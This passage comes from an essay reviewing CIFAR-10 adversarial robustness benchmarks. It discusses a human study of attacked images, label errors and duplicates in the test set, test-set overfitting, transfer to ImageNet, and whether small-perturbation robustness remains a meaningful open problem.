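People correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images that the model misclassified, and GPT-4 correctly classified 44.12%. If both were also right on the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46% for people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

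The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one person gave it that label with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people agreed on the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently made the image look like a different object. The others showed no clear object. All the perturbations were within 8/255, which is far less than the distance between any two CIFAR-10 images with different labels.

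Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The model classified 9,368 images correctly before the attack and misclassified 1,997 of them after it, an ASR of 21.3%. If all 727 invalid images were among those 1,997, removing them would lower the ASR to 14.7%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the 2,629 images misclassified under attack include 632 that the model also got wrong without one, and some of the invalid images may be among those 632.

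The people's 90.46% may match the predicted ceiling near 90% partly by luck, which would make the match weaker evidence than it looks. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unmodified ones, so they must also have misread 11% to 15% of the unmodified ones. Those errors amount to 3% to 4% of the whole test set, or roughly 30% to 40% of the number they made under attack. AutoAttack also generated the images to fool one particular network, and attacks on another would produce different images and perhaps a different human score.

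The three people all belonged to the research team, and they examined only images the model had misclassified. Removing invalid images from the failures alone can only raise a model's score. Some of the 7,371 apparent successes may also have been unclear, so a fair correction would require checking a sample of them. Still, with 727 cases, it seems safe to attribute some of the missing accuracy at 8/255 to invalid images.

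### Faults in the test set

Barz and Denzler found in *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2020) that 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. A model may have memorised these images and so resist larger changes to them, which would make its accuracy curve too high. The effect is small. If the record model of Bartoldson and colleagues classified all of these images correctly under attack, its accuracy on the rest would be 72.8%, compared with 73.7% on the full test set.

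*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong, compared with nearly 6% for ImageNet. A model that recognises the true object in a mislabelled image is marked wrong at every budget, which lowers its accuracy curve by up to half a percentage point. If the model instead predicts the incorrect dataset label, the image enters the ASR's denominator, and a small change that restores the true label counts as a successful attack. The ASR curve may then rise slightly too early.

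The CIFAR-10 test set is a narrow sample of images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) followed Krizhevsky's procedure to collect about 2,000 new test images, known as CIFAR-10.1, and found that ordinary classifiers were 4 to 10 percentage points less accurate on them. Accuracy curves for the new images would therefore start lower. An ASR curve always starts at zero, but it would probably rise faster, because whatever causes some of the new images to be misclassified should leave others closer to the decision boundary. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also describes robust accuracy as sensitive to the distribution of the input images. CIFAR-10.1 is too small to reliably distinguish defences with similar accuracy, because the standard error at 74% accuracy is about one percentage point.

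CIFAR-10 images are 32×32 pixels and contain little detail, so an attack can blur a deer into its background with a small change. Such successes raise the ASR curve without revealing a mistake by the model, especially at large distortion budgets.

Researchers have tested on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for more than fifteen years, and some also use them to choose settings. Bartoldson and colleagues picked their learning rates and batch sizes by accuracy on attacked test images, and Wu, Song and colleagues compared settings of their training loss by test accuracy. Choosing the best of several results favours lucky ones. If a hundred defences all had a true robust accuracy of 70% and independent sampling errors, the best would score about 71.1%. Real defences are all tested on the same images, so their errors are not independent and the effect should be smaller.

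Recht and colleagues found little sign of such overfitting among ordinary classifiers. The more accurate models lost less accuracy on the new images, the opposite of what one would expect if their lead came from overfitting to the old test set. Attacks can also overfit, and Croce and colleagues warn that researchers have tested so many on the models of Mądry and colleagues and of TRADES that some may work unusually well on those two. Such an attack would give too low an ASR curve for a new defence, making that defence look better than the old ones.

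Duplicates and wrong labels each shift the curve by less than a point, while the 4 to 10 points lost on CIFAR-10.1 equal several years of progress in the record. All the models are tested on the same faulty set, so a ten-point gap between two of them is unlikely to be an artefact, though a one-point gap might be.

### Whether results carry over to ImageNet

WideResNets long led the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards while transformers led on ImageNet, as Wu, Song and colleagues note. They suspected that transformers needed more data. With 50 million synthetic images, their 85-million-parameter transformer reached 71.31% on CIFAR-10, against 70.69% for a WideResNet with three times as many parameters. A lead that small could be chance, but the transformer no longer trailed.

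The training method had to change as well. The transformer reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with the usual optimiser for WideResNets, compared with 94.35% with another optimiser. Anyone who tested transformers on CIFAR-10 with the usual data and settings would have rejected an architecture that works well on ImageNet.

Other findings about training agree better between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data* cites evidence that larger models are generally more robust on ImageNet under AutoAttack, as they are on CIFAR-10. Robust models also lose a similar amount of clean accuracy on the two datasets. Bunzel compared them with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, compared with 14.0 on CIFAR-100. But the standard ImageNet budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR budget, so the match between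 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may depend on the choice of budgets.

A result that appears on more than one dataset can still be wrong if the attack used to measure it has the same weakness on each. Amini and colleagues reported that their operation produced gains of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, 2.1 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on ImageNet. They measured all three gains with AutoAttack, and a better attack has since removed the one on CIFAR-10.

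The ranking of attacks on CIFAR-10 partly holds on ImageNet. At the usual ℓ2 budgets, the ensemble of Scionis and colleagues beat AutoAttack by an average of 0.7 points on the CIFAR-10 models and nearly 3 points on the ImageNet models. Transfer attacks differ more between the datasets, as with the momentum and resizing variants in Dong and colleagues' benchmark.

### An unsolved problem or a remote one

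Few attackers, if any, would have a copy of the model's weights and need to keep their changes to a 32×32 image within 8/255 per value. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem and observe that even here progress has been slow and weak evaluations have often held it back. On this view, a one-point gain on the leaderboard does little to improve the security of any system in use.

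They mainly argue, though, that the field's newer problems, which involve large language models, are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. This is also a reason to keep using CIFAR-10. Anyone can easily refute a false claim about it, as happened with the 75.28%, while there is no equally simple test of whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

Bartoldson and colleagues make the related argument that if researchers can't defend a classifier with ten classes and tiny images, they have little reason to expect success with much larger models. Success on CIFAR-10 wouldn't show that larger models can be defended, however, because the solution might rely on hundreds of millions of synthetic images or other means that larger problems don't allow.

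The human study weakens the claim that the benchmark is unsolved, since no model should be expected to reach 100% on images that no longer look like their original class. But on the images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged valid, the model is still 17 points behind their estimate for people. Proven accuracy is much lower. The one RobustBench entry described there as verifiably robust has a proven accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, and it classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly.
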